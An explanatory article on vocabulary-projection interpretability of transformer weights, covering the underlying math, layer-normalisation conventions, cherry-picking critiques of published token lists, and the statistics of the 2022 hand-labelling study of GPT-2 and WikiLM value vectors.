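# Cherry-picking and subjective labels in vocabulary-projection explanations of transformer components

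## How a weight vector becomes a list of words

Vocabulary projection is a way of interpreting the weights of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A researcher picks a vector from the weights, multiplies it by the matrix that turns the model's final state into scores for words, and looks at the words with the highest scores. If those words seem to have something in common, the researcher names it (for example, "food and drink" or "past-tense verbs") and claims that the vector stands for that concept. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. It takes very little computation, because each vector needs only one matrix multiplication and no text has to pass through the model.

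The problems arise when people interpret the lists. Even a small model contains tens of thousands of such vectors, and an author who prints the five most striking lists without describing the search is cherry-picking. Labelling a list is also subjective, since another reader might choose a different label or see no theme at all. How far such a claim can be trusted depends partly on what the calculation produces before anyone interprets it.

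### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that much of this research uses, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Some are fragments, such as "parency" and "iquette". "Thank" and "thank" are different tokens. Given any text, the model assigns every token a probability of coming next.

A transformer processes text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it keeps a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. The vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. A layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

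After the last layer, the model multiplies the state x by the output vocabulary matrix E, which has one row per token. (Papers also write it as U or W_U and call it the unembedding matrix. Some models use a single matrix both here and for encoding the input.) The score of a token w is the dot product of its row e_w with x: multiply the matching coordinates and add up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, Z:

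p(w) = exp(e_w · x) / Z

Elhage and colleagues point out that the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own, because one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave as before. Reading a vector's 768 numbers one by one is therefore not much use. Its dot products with the rows of E are more useful, because the rotation doesn't change them and each one corresponds to a word.

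### The feed-forward layer as a sum

Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the feed-forward part as a sum over its neurons. Neuron i has two vectors, a key k_i and a value vector v_i. The dot product of the key with the incoming state goes through a nonlinear function f, and the result, m_i = f(x · k_i), is the strength with which the neuron fires. The output of the layer is

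FFN(x) = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + … = Σ m_i v_i

The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 36,864 value vectors. These vectors stay fixed after training, and only the coefficients m_i change from one text to the next.

Now take a single term of the sum, add it to the state and apply E. Matrix multiplication distributes over addition, so

E(x + m_i v_i) = Ex + m_i (E v_i)

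and the neuron changes the score of token w by e_w · (m_i v_i), which equals m_i times e_w · v_i. The vector r_i = E v_i is the vocabulary projection of the value vector. It holds one number for every token, r_i(w) = e_w · v_i, and Geva and colleagues call this number the static score because it does not depend on the input. The coefficient m_i does depend on the input, but it is the same for all tokens. As long as it is positive, a stronger or weaker firing stretches or shrinks all the score changes together and leaves their order alone. A researcher can therefore sort r_i once, without running the model, and take the highest-scoring tokens as the ones that the neuron promotes. That is the top-token list.

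Probabilities need a little more care than scores. Geva and colleagues write the new probability of w as proportional to exp(e_w · x) · exp(e_w · m_i v_i), and they conclude that a positive score raises a token's probability while a negative one lowers it. But this treats Z as a constant, and the update changes Z as well. Dividing the new probability by the old one gives

p_new(w) / p_old(w) = exp(m_i r_i(w)) / Σ_u p_old(u) exp(m_i r_i(u))

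The denominator is an average of the same exponentials over the whole vocabulary, weighted by how probable each token already was. A token becomes more probable only if its exponential exceeds that average, so one with a modest positive score can lose probability to others that score higher. The sign of a single score therefore doesn't reliably show whether the token gained or lost probability. The order of the list is reliable for comparing two tokens, because the update always multiplies the odds of w against u by exp(m_i (r_i(w) − r_i(u))).

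TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, includes a related correction in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the library can subtract the mean row from the output matrix. This shifts the scores relative to zero but keeps their order.

Even a neuron with a clean word list usually contributes only a small part of its layer's output. Geva and colleagues measured each neuron's contribution by multiplying the absolute value of its coefficient by the length of its value vector. In a larger GPT-2 model, the ten strongest of a layer's 4,096 neurons typically accounted for about 5% of the layer's total.

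### When the coefficient is negative

If the coefficient is negative, the tokens at the bottom of the ranking get the largest increase, and those at the top, which a paper would print, get the largest decrease.

Whether a neuron's coefficient can be negative depends on the function f. ReLU, a common choice, never goes below zero. GPT-2 uses GeLU, a smoother function that can go below zero, and Geva and colleagues found that neurons with negative coefficients sometimes rank among the ten strongest in a GPT-2 layer. The problem is much more serious in newer models such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo, whose neurons are gated. Each gated neuron has two input vectors, which give two dot products. Its coefficient is one dot product, passed through a nonlinear function, times the other, which can be positive or negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*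 (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that strong activations of such a neuron can therefore have either sign, so the neuron adds its output vector in one context and subtracts it in another.

They also note that flipping the signs of both a gated neuron's second input vector and its output vector leaves the neuron's computation unchanged. But it swaps the neuron's lists of top and bottom tokens. The output vector's weights alone therefore cannot determine which end of the ranking should be called "promoted".

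### Five words in two dimensions

Suppose a toy model has a state with two coordinates, a vocabulary of five words, and the value vector v = (1, 0.5). The state is zero before the update, so every word starts with a probability of 20%. The row for "tea" in E is (3, 1), so its score is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. The other scores are calculated in the same way.

| Word | Row of E | Score | Probability if m = 1 | Probability if m = −1 |
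|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (3, 1) | 3.5 | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| coffee | (2, 2) | 3.0 | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| soup | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 7.6% | 1.7% |
| Monday | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.7% | 7.4% |
| whose | (−2, −1) | −2.5 | 0.1% | 90.3% |

The top three words are "tea", "coffee" and "soup", so a reader might label the vector "food and drink". A reader who saw only the first two would more likely choose "hot drinks". "Soup" has a positive score, but its probability falls from 20% to 7.6% when the neuron fires with a coefficient of 1, because the scores of "tea" and "coffee" rise much more. With a coefficient of −1, the vector mostly promotes "whose", so a label about food would poorly describe what the neuron does in that context.

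### Conventions that change the list

The derivation so far leaves out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and most other models apply to the state before multiplying it by E. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The division alone rescales every score equally, but the gains can reorder the list. In the toy model, gains of 0.4 and 2.4 turn v into (0.4, 1.2), and the ranking becomes "coffee", "tea", "Monday", "soup", "whose", with "Monday" replacing "soup" in the top three.

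Geva and colleagues tested how much layer normalisation matters in GPT-2 by comparing the top 30 tokens for every value vector with and without it. The average overlap was 64.5%, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists combined. That corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. They concluded that normalisation does not change the projection substantially and that the same concepts come out either way. That seems fair for a theme that runs through most of a list, but less clearly so for a small one, because as few as four tokens could count as a pattern in their annotation study, and normalisation changes six or seven of the 30. Their comparison with random vectors, which gave an overlap of about 0%, adds little reassurance, since two unrelated lists of 30 from a vocabulary of 50,257 would hardly ever share a token.

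No way of normalising a single value vector is obviously correct, because the model only ever normalises the whole state. Adding one component changes the state's standard deviation, and therefore the scale of everything else in the sum. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from ignoring this in GPT-2 Small. They estimated each attention head's direct effect on the score of the correct next token while holding the scale fixed, and the estimates missed the true effect by about 49% of its average size. In a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalisation, the error was zero. They tested attention heads, not feed-forward neurons, so the 49% figure does not carry over to value vectors, though the source of the error is the same.

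Papers therefore compute the projection in different ways. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) applies the final layer normalisation before projecting. *SWEET* (2026), a paper on editing weights so that models rely less on spurious features, averages the projections of three neighbouring layers and applies no normalisation, output bias, token filtering or removal of duplicates. The older interface of TransformerLens merged the normalisation weights into the neighbouring matrices by default, while the current one leaves the original weights alone, so the same analysis can start from a different matrix after an upgrade.

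Filtering can change which theme a list seems to show. Geva and colleagues print the top ten tokens of one GPT-2 value vector, and nine of them are forms of "thank" or "thanks" that differ in capitals or in characters that the printed table does not show. The tenth is "congratulations". Merging the duplicates would make room for several more words, which might or might not fit the theme. Tokens whose rows of E are extremely long are another problem, because they can get extreme scores for many unrelated vectors. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, mask known "glitch tokens" of this kind when they search for readable directions.

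Projection is also better suited to later layers than to early ones, because it treats a vector from a middle layer as if it already used the coordinates of the final state, and it leaves out whatever later layers do with that vector.

### Where judgement enters

Once a researcher has fixed the vector and the conventions, anyone who calculates the ranking will get the same words in the same order. The researcher uses judgement to decide which vector to project, how long a list to read, which of its tokens to group together, and what to call the group.

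The first choice is which vectors to show. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 value vectors, so papers print only a few, which may be a random sample or the best examples from a long search. The length of each word list also matters because it can change the label, as in the toy example, where two words and three words led to different labels. *SWEET* prints 10 tokens per list, Geva and colleagues gave their annotators 30, and Avrahamy and colleagues pass 50 to a language model that writes the description.

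Tokens are hard to group because they appear without context. Geva and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 of a value vector with the tokens "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". "Coffee" is easy to place, but "bar" could mean a place that serves beer, a metal rod or the legal profession, and it joins the group only because of the other words in the list. A reader who has already settled on a theme will find such ambiguous words easy to include.

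The next step is to name the group. "Drinks" leaves out the burgers and the sushi, and "food and drink" does not quite cover the bar. "Eating out" covers all seven words, but it also suggests that "waiter" and "menu" should appear near the top of the ranking, which someone would have to check.

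## Choosing which vectors to show

Authors print token lists as evidence for two kinds of claim. An existence claim is that at least one component has a readable list, as in "GPT-2 has a value vector that promotes words for food and drink". One readable list provides most of the evidence needed for such a claim. A prevalence claim is about what share of components have readable lists, as in "Value vectors usually stand for concepts". Readable lists cannot support this kind of claim unless the reader also knows how many unreadable ones the author left out.

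A paper can make both kinds of claim, with separate evidence for each. Geva and colleagues print six example lists, three from GPT-2 and three from a model trained on Wikipedia. One is the list with "coffee", "sushi" and the ambiguous "bar". To estimate how common such lists are, they used a different set of vectors, drawing 10 at random from each layer, or 120 in GPT-2.

### What six lists can show

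Suppose that one value vector in 200 (a made-up rate) gives a clean list, meaning one that nearly any reader would label the same way. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 value vectors, so about 184 of them would be clean. An author could fill thirty tables of six vectors each without repeating a vector or showing any of the other 36,680. A reader could not tell any of these tables from one made with a model whose vectors were all clean.

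A reader can infer from six hand-picked lists only that at least six of the 36,864 vectors are clean, so the true share could be anywhere from one in 6,144 to 100%.

The same six lists would be much stronger evidence that clean vectors are common if the author had drawn them at random. If one vector in 200 is clean, the chance of drawing six clean vectors in a row is (1/200)⁶, or one in 64 trillion. About 61% of all the vectors would have to be clean for that chance to reach 5%. The printed table would look identical whether the vectors were drawn at random or picked by hand, so the reader needs to know how the author chose them.

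Random samples can miss rare kinds of vectors. If one vector in 200 is clean, a random sample of 120 has about a 55% chance (0.995¹²⁰) of containing no clean vectors.

### Choices that enlarge the pool

The figure of 184 counts only one list per vector. But an author can also read the bottom of the ranking, which matters when a neuron's coefficient is negative. Counting both ends gives 73,728 lists, of which about 369 would be clean at the same rate.

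The author can then choose how many tokens to print. The first 10 tokens may share a theme that is no longer clear by the thirtieth, and an author who chooses the length after seeing the list can stop before the theme fades. The author can also try the projection with or without layer normalisation, and with either vocabulary matrix if the model has separate ones for input and output.

With two ends of the ranking, three lengths and two projections, each vector has twelve versions. If each version independently had a one-in-200 chance of being clean, about 2,150 vectors would have at least one clean version. The versions are far from independent, since a vector's top 10 tokens are also the first third of its top 30, so the real number would be lower, though still higher than 184. Readers could not tell from the printed table how many versions the author had tried.

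Choosing a layer adds no lists to the pool, but it can make the clean ones look more common. If half of the 184 clean vectors were in one layer, 3% of that layer's vectors would be clean, six times the share in the whole model. Researchers who sample at random can still choose which layers to sample from. Avrahamy and colleagues drew 100 neurons at random from each of four layers, two in a Gemma model and two in a Llama model, and say they chose those layers because they line up well with the vocabulary. Their main averages therefore describe neurons in favourable layers. They also ran their method on early, middle and late layers. It always beat a random baseline but did best from the middle layers onwards.

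### The charge of cherry-picking

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black of the AI company Conjecture wrote that anyone who tried the code of an earlier paper would quickly see that its headline results were "quite cherrypicked". In their view, most neurons had no readable list and looked polysemantic, meaning each mixed several unrelated concepts.

Millidge and Black identified the paper only by a link and described its idea as projecting many of a model's weight matrices to the vocabulary. It was almost certainly *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022), which proposed this, whereas the earlier study by Geva and colleagues covered only value vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also presents Millidge and Black's method as factorising the matrices that Dar and colleagues had projected.

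Dar and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and they chose their examples in four ways:

| Examples | Pool | How they chose |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 384 heads | By hand |
| Feed-forward keys with their value vectors | The roughly 5% of pairs whose top-100 lists overlap by at least 15% | At random |
| Feed-forward vectors on a given topic | All value vectors, or all keys | By closeness to a few words on the topic |
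| Weight changes after further training | The retrained layers of a smaller GPT-2 | At random |

The charge of cherry-picking applies best to the attention heads. For each head, Dar and colleagues score every pair of tokens by how strongly attending to the first would promote the second, and they print the 50 highest-scoring pairs. One head links the first letter of a word to its last token, as in "G" and "vernment". They write that they chose the heads manually, but they don't give their criteria or report how many heads were unreadable. They also filtered some of the lists, which they mark with asterisks, by removing pairs that match a token with itself or by keeping only tokens that occur in a collection of film reviews.

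For the feed-forward pairs, Dar and colleagues state both the filter and the share of pairs that pass it. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 pairs, so the random examples come from a pool of about 4,900. They conclude from these examples that a key and its value vector are often about similar topics. But a pair enters the pool only if its two lists already share many tokens, so the filter produces part of that similarity. A separate test, which involved no hand-picking, provides better evidence. They compared every key with its own value vector and then with a shuffled one, and the real pairs overlapped more. However, this test measures how similar two lists are, and two lists can be similar even if neither is readable.

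The topic search is even more selective. Dar and colleagues average the embeddings of words such as "cm", "kg" and "inches" and rank all the value vectors by their dot product with the average. Apart from a correction for the mean embedding, that dot product is the vector's average score on the chosen words. The top-ranked vector is the one that promotes those words most, so we should expect its list to look like units of measurement. This is a sensible way to find such a vector, but it does not show what the other vectors are like.

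For the last group of examples, they trained the smallest GPT-2 further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the differences. Words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" often ranked highest for the difference or its negative. Accepting either sign gives every vector two chances to look relevant. But they sampled these differences at random, and they report that two of the six groups of weights, including the value vectors, did not show the pattern.

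Many of these lists also depend on a less visible choice, the matrix used to project the vectors. A value vector writes to the model's state, so the natural way to read it is to multiply it by the vocabulary matrix. A key is compared with the state, so the derivation calls for an inverse of the vocabulary matrix. Dar and colleagues use the transpose instead because, in their tests, it preserved more of the information in the original vectors when they kept only a short list of top tokens. That is a good technical reason, but the inverse would have produced different lists.

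Millidge and Black directed their charge of cherry-picking at the neuron examples, for which Dar and colleagues disclose the most about their selection. Disclosed selection is not cherry-picking, so the charge fails for the feed-forward examples, but it partly holds for the attention heads. The complaint is still understandable, because Dar and colleagues' abstract presents a framework for interpreting all of a model's parameters, while most of the readable examples come from small, favourable groups.

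Millidge and Black may still be right that most neurons have no readable list, but they gave no count. The 5% figure does not settle the question either, because a value vector can have a readable list without sharing tokens with its key.

### What Millidge and Black showed instead

Millidge and Black's solution was to project singular vectors instead. Singular value decomposition rewrites a weight matrix M as a product USV. U and V hold directions, called singular vectors, and S holds a number for each pair of directions that measures how strongly M stretches its input along them. Millidge and Black took the singular vectors with as many entries as the model's state, projected them in order from strongest to weakest, and reported readable lists "with high reliability and without cherrypicking".

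Printing the first several singular vectors of a matrix in their fixed order removes one important choice, because the author cannot skip the dull ones. The first column is dull in most of the tables because the strongest singular vector usually just ranks very common words highest.

They still had to choose which matrices to show. For attention, they show several of the 16 heads in layer 22 of GPT-2 medium. Head 10 is mostly about writing, recording and the press, head 15 about organisations and groups, and head 8 about places. Head 3 has no overall theme, but its individual singular vectors cover cold, rain, dogs and the undead. They also include head 2, which is hard to interpret because some of its singular vectors pick out punctuation and others look meaningless.

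Including head 2 was more candid than most displays, and it shows that unreadable heads exist, but not how common they are. Layer 22 was also a favourable place to look. Millidge and Black report that readability peaks at about layers 15 to 22 and that most singular vectors are unreadable at about layer 5. They did publish a notebook in which anyone could inspect the other heads and layers.

Millidge and Black see "no obvious way to cherrypick" among the feed-forward layers, because these layers are not divided into heads and GPT-2 medium has only 24 of them. Choosing from 24 layers does leave far less room for selection than choosing from 98,304 neurons. But each layer has an input matrix and an output matrix, which makes 48 tables. Flipping the signs of both singular vectors in a pair leaves M unchanged, so the choice of sign is arbitrary and each table has a second version made from the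 bottom of the rankings. The feed-forward tables for which they name a layer come from layers 16, 20 and 21, all in the later part of the model.

The number of singular vectors matters more. Each of these matrices has up to 1,024, and Millidge and Black's main claim, which they support with their own labelling, concerns the top 50 in later layers. They add that the lists tend to be unreadable by about the hundredth vector. Their claim of high reliability therefore covers roughly the strongest 5% of directions. Starting with those is reasonable because the matrix acts most strongly along them, but it makes the comparison with neurons uneven, since Millidge and Black compare the strongest singular vectors with neurons in general. A fairer test would sample both at random or rank the neurons by strength as well.

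Researchers have continued to use the approach. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* describes the feed-forward matrices as having "a natural decomposition into orthogonal, interpretable rank-1 subspaces". Each subspace comes from one pair of singular vectors. Because this claim is about whole matrices, a table of the leading directions could not establish it alone.

### How unusual the chosen vectors can be

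Avrahamy and colleagues measured how far one well-known collection of vectors differs from ordinary neurons. Their measure is kurtosis, which shows how much weight a set of numbers has in its extremes. For a vocabulary projection with scores z_w, mean μ and standard deviation σ over a vocabulary of V tokens, the formula is

kurtosis = (1/V) Σ_w ((z_w − μ) / σ)⁴

Kurtosis depends almost entirely on the tokens far from the mean, because it raises each score's distance from the mean to the fourth power. Scores that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. With 50,257 such scores, one for each token in GPT-2's vocabulary, moving 20 of them (0.04%) to ten standard deviations above the mean raises the kurtosis to about 6.5.

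A vector that promotes a single concept should look something like this, with a small group of related tokens far above the rest. But any 20 tokens would raise the kurtosis by the same amount, whether or not they were related, and so would 20 tokens at the bottom of the ranking. High kurtosis shows that a few tokens score far from the rest, but someone still has to read them to find out whether they belong together.

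The collection came from Hong and colleagues, who in 2025 picked out neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B whose projections each seemed to show a single concept. They called these neurons concept vectors and found that disabling them made the models worse at producing knowledge about those concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of the concept vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers, where higher kurtosis means a sharper projection. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

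Anyone who took the concept vectors as a fair sample of neurons would badly overestimate how sharp a typical projection is. But one random neuron in ten in Llama-2-7B has a projection at least as sharp as the median concept vector's, so either many more concept vectors remain to be found or many sharp projections have no single theme. Both may be true, and kurtosis cannot distinguish between them.

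Comparing neurons within the same layers was important. In a related model, OLMo-2-7B, Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis rises sharply early in training and becomes concentrated in the middle and final layers. If they had drawn the random neurons from the whole model, the choice of layers could have caused part of the gap.

### When selection is legitimate

For some purposes, an author should pick the best vectors. To show that a value vector can promote a single concept, an author needs a good example and should search for one. A random sample of 120 vectors would probably miss a kind that occurs once in 200, as calculated earlier.

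The same applies to someone who wants to use the vectors. When Geva and colleagues wanted to make GPT-2's output less toxic, they searched the top-token lists for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten vectors by hand. Those ten vectors only had to reduce toxicity, whether or not the other 99.9% resembled them.

The weakness of an existence claim based on a search is that searching also turns up lists that look meaningful by chance. Suppose a vector with no learned meaning gives a clean-looking list once in 10,000 tries. A search through 36,864 such vectors would find three or four, and a search through both ends of each ranking would find about seven, enough to fill a table of six. An author who relies on a few excellent examples therefore needs to know how often meaningless vectors produce equally good ones, and that rate has to be lower for a larger search.

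## Labelling lists by hand: the 2022 study of feed-forward value vectors

Geva and colleagues' 2022 study set the pattern for labelling top-token lists by hand. They asked people to read the lists of 280 randomly sampled value vectors, along with lists from random vectors that no model had learned, and to mark the words that seemed to belong together.

### The task

The value vectors came from two models, ten from each layer. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and supplied 120 vectors. The other 160 came from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. WikiLM has a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words, many of them rare.

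The labellers were graduate students in natural language processing. For each vector, they read the top 30 tokens and looked for patterns that covered at least four of them. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). WikiLM had a third class, names, because names make up a large part of its vocabulary. The WikiLM lists also came with a short description of each word, taken from the dictionary database WordNet or, if WordNet had none, from Wikipedia.

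Even at five minutes per list, a labeller would need more than 3,000 hours to label every value vector in the smallest GPT-2 by hand. Later researchers have mostly used language models instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues rule out manual labelling because they want a method that can describe millions of components. They give the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to GPT-4o mini, which writes the description. Avrahamy and colleagues give their labelling model passages of text as well as tokens.

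The 2022 task was adapted from earlier work on keys, the vectors that determine when a neuron fires. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 keys from the same Wikipedia model. For each key, one expert looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 sentence openings that activated it most strongly. The experts found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. This could mean that every key responds to something recognisable, or that an expert can find a pattern in almost any 25 pieces of text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues argued that three matches would be unlikely among randomly drawn sentences, but they did not give the experts any random sentences to read. The 2022 study partly addresses this by including random vectors.

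### What the labellers found

The main result is the share of top-30 tokens that the labellers assigned to a concept:

| Source of the lists | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole-layer outputs, leaving out stopwords and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

Geva and colleagues drew the random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In both models, the random lists scored a little over two-fifths as high as the real lists. The value vectors therefore did better than chance, but the 37% and 55.1% scores overstate the result unless they are compared with the random baseline.

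In GPT-2, the labellers marked 24.9% of the tokens from value vectors as semantic, against 4% of those from random vectors. They used only two classes for GPT-2, so the other tokens they classified must have been syntactic, about 12% for both kinds of vector. Nearly all of the difference between real and random vectors was therefore in the semantic tokens. GPT-2 probably has some value vectors for grammatical categories, since one of the printed examples lists "which", "whose", "whom", "who" and "wherein", a grouping unlikely to be chance. But the overall share of syntactic tokens is no evidence that such vectors are common.

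In WikiLM, the labellers found no semantic or syntactic patterns in the random lists, so names accounted for the entire 22.7%. This makes the semantic and syntactic patterns in the real lists more convincing, but a group of names in a WikiLM list is weak evidence of a learned concept, since random vectors produced such groups too.

All of these comparisons rest on only ten random vectors, or 300 tokens, per model. The 4% for semantic concepts in GPT-2 is about 12 tokens. Since each pattern needs at least four tokens, those 12 represent at most three patterns and possibly only one. A single list in which every word fitted a theme would raise the random figure by ten percentage points.

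The small sample matters most for the claim about layers. Geva and colleagues report that the share of matching tokens ranged from 40% to 70% across WikiLM's layers and from 20% to 65% across GPT-2's, and conclude that value vectors in all layers encode a small set of well-defined concepts. WikiLM supports this fairly well, because even its lowest-scoring layer is far above the random figure. The support from GPT-2 is weaker, because its lowest-scoring layer is only about four points above the random figure and each side of that comparison has ten vectors.

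### Whole-layer outputs

The last two rows of the table show whether splitting a layer into neurons helps. Geva and colleagues projected ten randomly chosen outputs of each whole layer and had the top tokens labelled in the same way. They concluded that these outputs are much less interpretable than individual value vectors, and that the split is therefore necessary.

The conclusion depends on what counts as a concept. In GPT-2, the outputs scored higher than the value vectors, 46% against 37%. But 34.2 of those 46 points came from the label "stopwords/punctuation", and without it the outputs scored only 11.8%. Leaving it out is reasonable, since a list of commas and common words like "the" explains little about what a layer does. The value vectors' figures stayed the same, so Geva and colleagues either applied the exclusion only to the outputs or had nothing to exclude from the value vectors.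 This probably makes little difference, because a separate analysis in the paper found that the vectors behind the most extreme score changes, which promote either very common or very unlikely tokens, made up less than 2% of each model's value vectors.

After the exclusion, though, the layer outputs score lower than random vectors in both models. The outputs clearly carry information, because the model uses them. A low share of labelled tokens may mean only that this information does not show up as a group of related words at the top of a ranking. A value vector whose list looks like nonsense may likewise carry information that the list does not show.

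### A share of tokens is not a share of vectors

The 37% is a share of tokens, not the share of GPT-2's value vectors that are interpretable. The labellers read 120 lists of 30 tokens, or 3,600 tokens, and assigned about 1,320 of them to concepts. Those tokens could be spread evenly, with 11 in every list, or they could fill 44 lists completely and leave the other 76 with no pattern. The percentage would be the same in both cases, although the models would be very different.

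If a list counts as readable when more than half of its 30 tokens belong to some pattern, then given the published percentage, anywhere from 0 to 82 of the 120 lists could be readable. Geva and colleagues do not report how many lists passed any such threshold or how many had no pattern.

The 2022 study reports an average of 1.1 concepts per list for GPT-2 and 1.5 for WikiLM. An average of 1.1 could still mean that many lists have none and others have two or three. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found a lopsided distribution in automated readability scores for the singular vectors of attention matrices in a small model, Pythia 125M. Most singular vectors scored no better than those of random matrices, while a minority formed a long tail of high scores. If concepts are distributed as unevenly across GPT-2's value vectors, the average describes hardly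 any of them.

The patterns in the random lists were, on average, about as large as those in GPT-2's real lists, but only half as common. The real lists averaged 11 matching tokens and 1.1 concepts each, and the random lists averaged roughly five matching tokens and half a concept, so both had about ten tokens per concept. Because that is well above the required minimum of four, a stricter minimum might not have removed the patterns in the random lists.

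### One list, word by word

Geva and colleagues print one completed list, from a value vector in layer 6 of WikiLM. The labeller found two patterns, "positions/directions" and "naming", and left three words unassigned:

| Label | Words |
|---|---|
| Positions/directions (24) | front, ahead, forward, preceded, Before, before, rear, fore, Past, prior, anterior, upperparts, lead, backwards, aft, preceding, upstream, posterior, Pre, north, east, Then, northbound, leading |
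| Naming (3) | Name, surname, name |
| None (3) | hind, Etymology, chin |

This list has 27 of its 30 words assigned (90%), far above WikiLM's average of 55.1%. It is presumably one of the easier lists, but it still required several debatable decisions.

The label "Positions/directions" fits "front", "rear", "aft" and "north" well. It fits "Then" and "Pre" only if a position in time counts, and six other words ("preceded", "Before", "before", "Past", "prior" and "preceding") are also mainly about time. Another labeller could reasonably have split the group into 16 words about space and 8 about time. The split would have added a concept without changing the share of matching tokens.

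The labeller used "Naming" for a pattern that occurs in only three words, although labellers were instructed to ignore such patterns. Two of the three are the same word with and without a capital letter. "Etymology", the history of a word, would have been an obvious fourth, but the labeller left it out.

The omission of "hind" is odder. The word means "rear", as in "hind legs", and belongs with "aft" and "posterior", but the attached description is of a spotted fish that resembles a grouper. That may be why the labeller passed over it, though the labeller included other words with equally misleading descriptions. WordNet describes "prior" as the head of a religious order and "leading" as a strip of metal used in printing.

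Small corrections to these decisions can lower or raise the score. Enforcing the four-word rule removes "naming" and lowers the share from 90% to 80%. Adding "hind" to the first group and "Etymology" to the second raises it to 97%.

Reading the list differently would change the label much more than the score. "Anterior", "posterior", "upperparts", "fore", "hind", "rear" and "chin" could all come from a description of an animal's body, a plausible theme for a model trained on an encyclopedia. A reader who noticed this theme would expect the vector to promote words like "wing" and "tail", while a reader who accepted "positions/directions" would expect "south" and "behind". The study's percentages do not show which reading is right, because they measure how many words a labeller grouped, not whether the label was correct. Labellers did not even have to give a label, since the instructions made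 the description of each pattern optional.

### What the protocol leaves open

The instructions state that "the goal is to identify repetitive patterns occurring in the words". Their examples include animals, names of Indian actors and words starting with "dis-". Labellers are told to look up unfamiliar words on the web and may leave individual words blank. But the instructions do not mention that a whole list might contain no pattern, and a conscientious student who has spent several minutes on 30 words may be reluctant to report finding none.

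This pressure would do little harm if it affected the real and random lists equally, since comparing them would cancel much of it out. That requires blinding, meaning the labellers don't know which lists are random. Geva and colleagues do not report any blinding. If the students knew which lists were random, they may have searched those less hard, and some of the gap between 37% and 16% would then reflect a difference in effort. Mixing the lists together and hiding their origin would have taken almost no work, and the researchers may have done so without reporting it.

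The paper also doesn't say how many people labelled each list or how often they agreed. If one person read each list, as in the 2020 study of keys, the printed example is one person's opinion. Other papers report these details. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), three people who had passed a qualification test described each neuron from the image models, and the paper reports a measure of their agreement. For *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), two graduate students, neither of them an author, independently sorted 500 components into categories and disagreed on 14%. Choosing a category is easier than searching 30 words for an unknown number of patterns, so agreement on the value-vector lists could well have been lower, even before a correction for chance such as kappa.

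### Does difficulty make the figures too low?

Geva and colleagues argue that their figures underestimate how common concepts are, because labellers miss some patterns. They write that the task is hard because many tokens are rare words, fragments or words with several meanings. They also give examples of patterns that require knowledge a labeller may lack: "villages in Europe near rivers" and negative polarity items, which are words such as "ever" that occur mostly in negative sentences and questions.

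The first half of this is surely right, and "hind" is probably a small instance of it. But difficult words can also lead a labeller to see spurious patterns. A word with several meanings has several chances to fit a theme, and a labeller who looks up unfamiliar words will find some facts that they share by chance. Many European villages are near a river, for example, so a labeller who looked up four of them could easily choose that description whether or not the model had learned anything about rivers.

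A rough calculation shows how many misses the argument needs. Let c be the true share of tokens that belong to a learned concept, d the share of those tokens that labellers catch, and f the share of all other tokens that they assign to a pattern anyway. The observed share is then

observed = c × d + (1 − c) × f

The random vectors have no learned concepts, so they give an estimate of f, which is 16% for GPT-2. If the labellers caught every genuine token (d = 1), GPT-2's observed share of 37% would mean a true share of only 25%. The true share could be higher than 37% only if they missed more than 27% of the genuine tokens. For WikiLM, f is 22.7%, and perfect detection would put the true share at 42%. The published 55.1% would be too low only if the labellers missed more than 18.5% of the genuine tokens.

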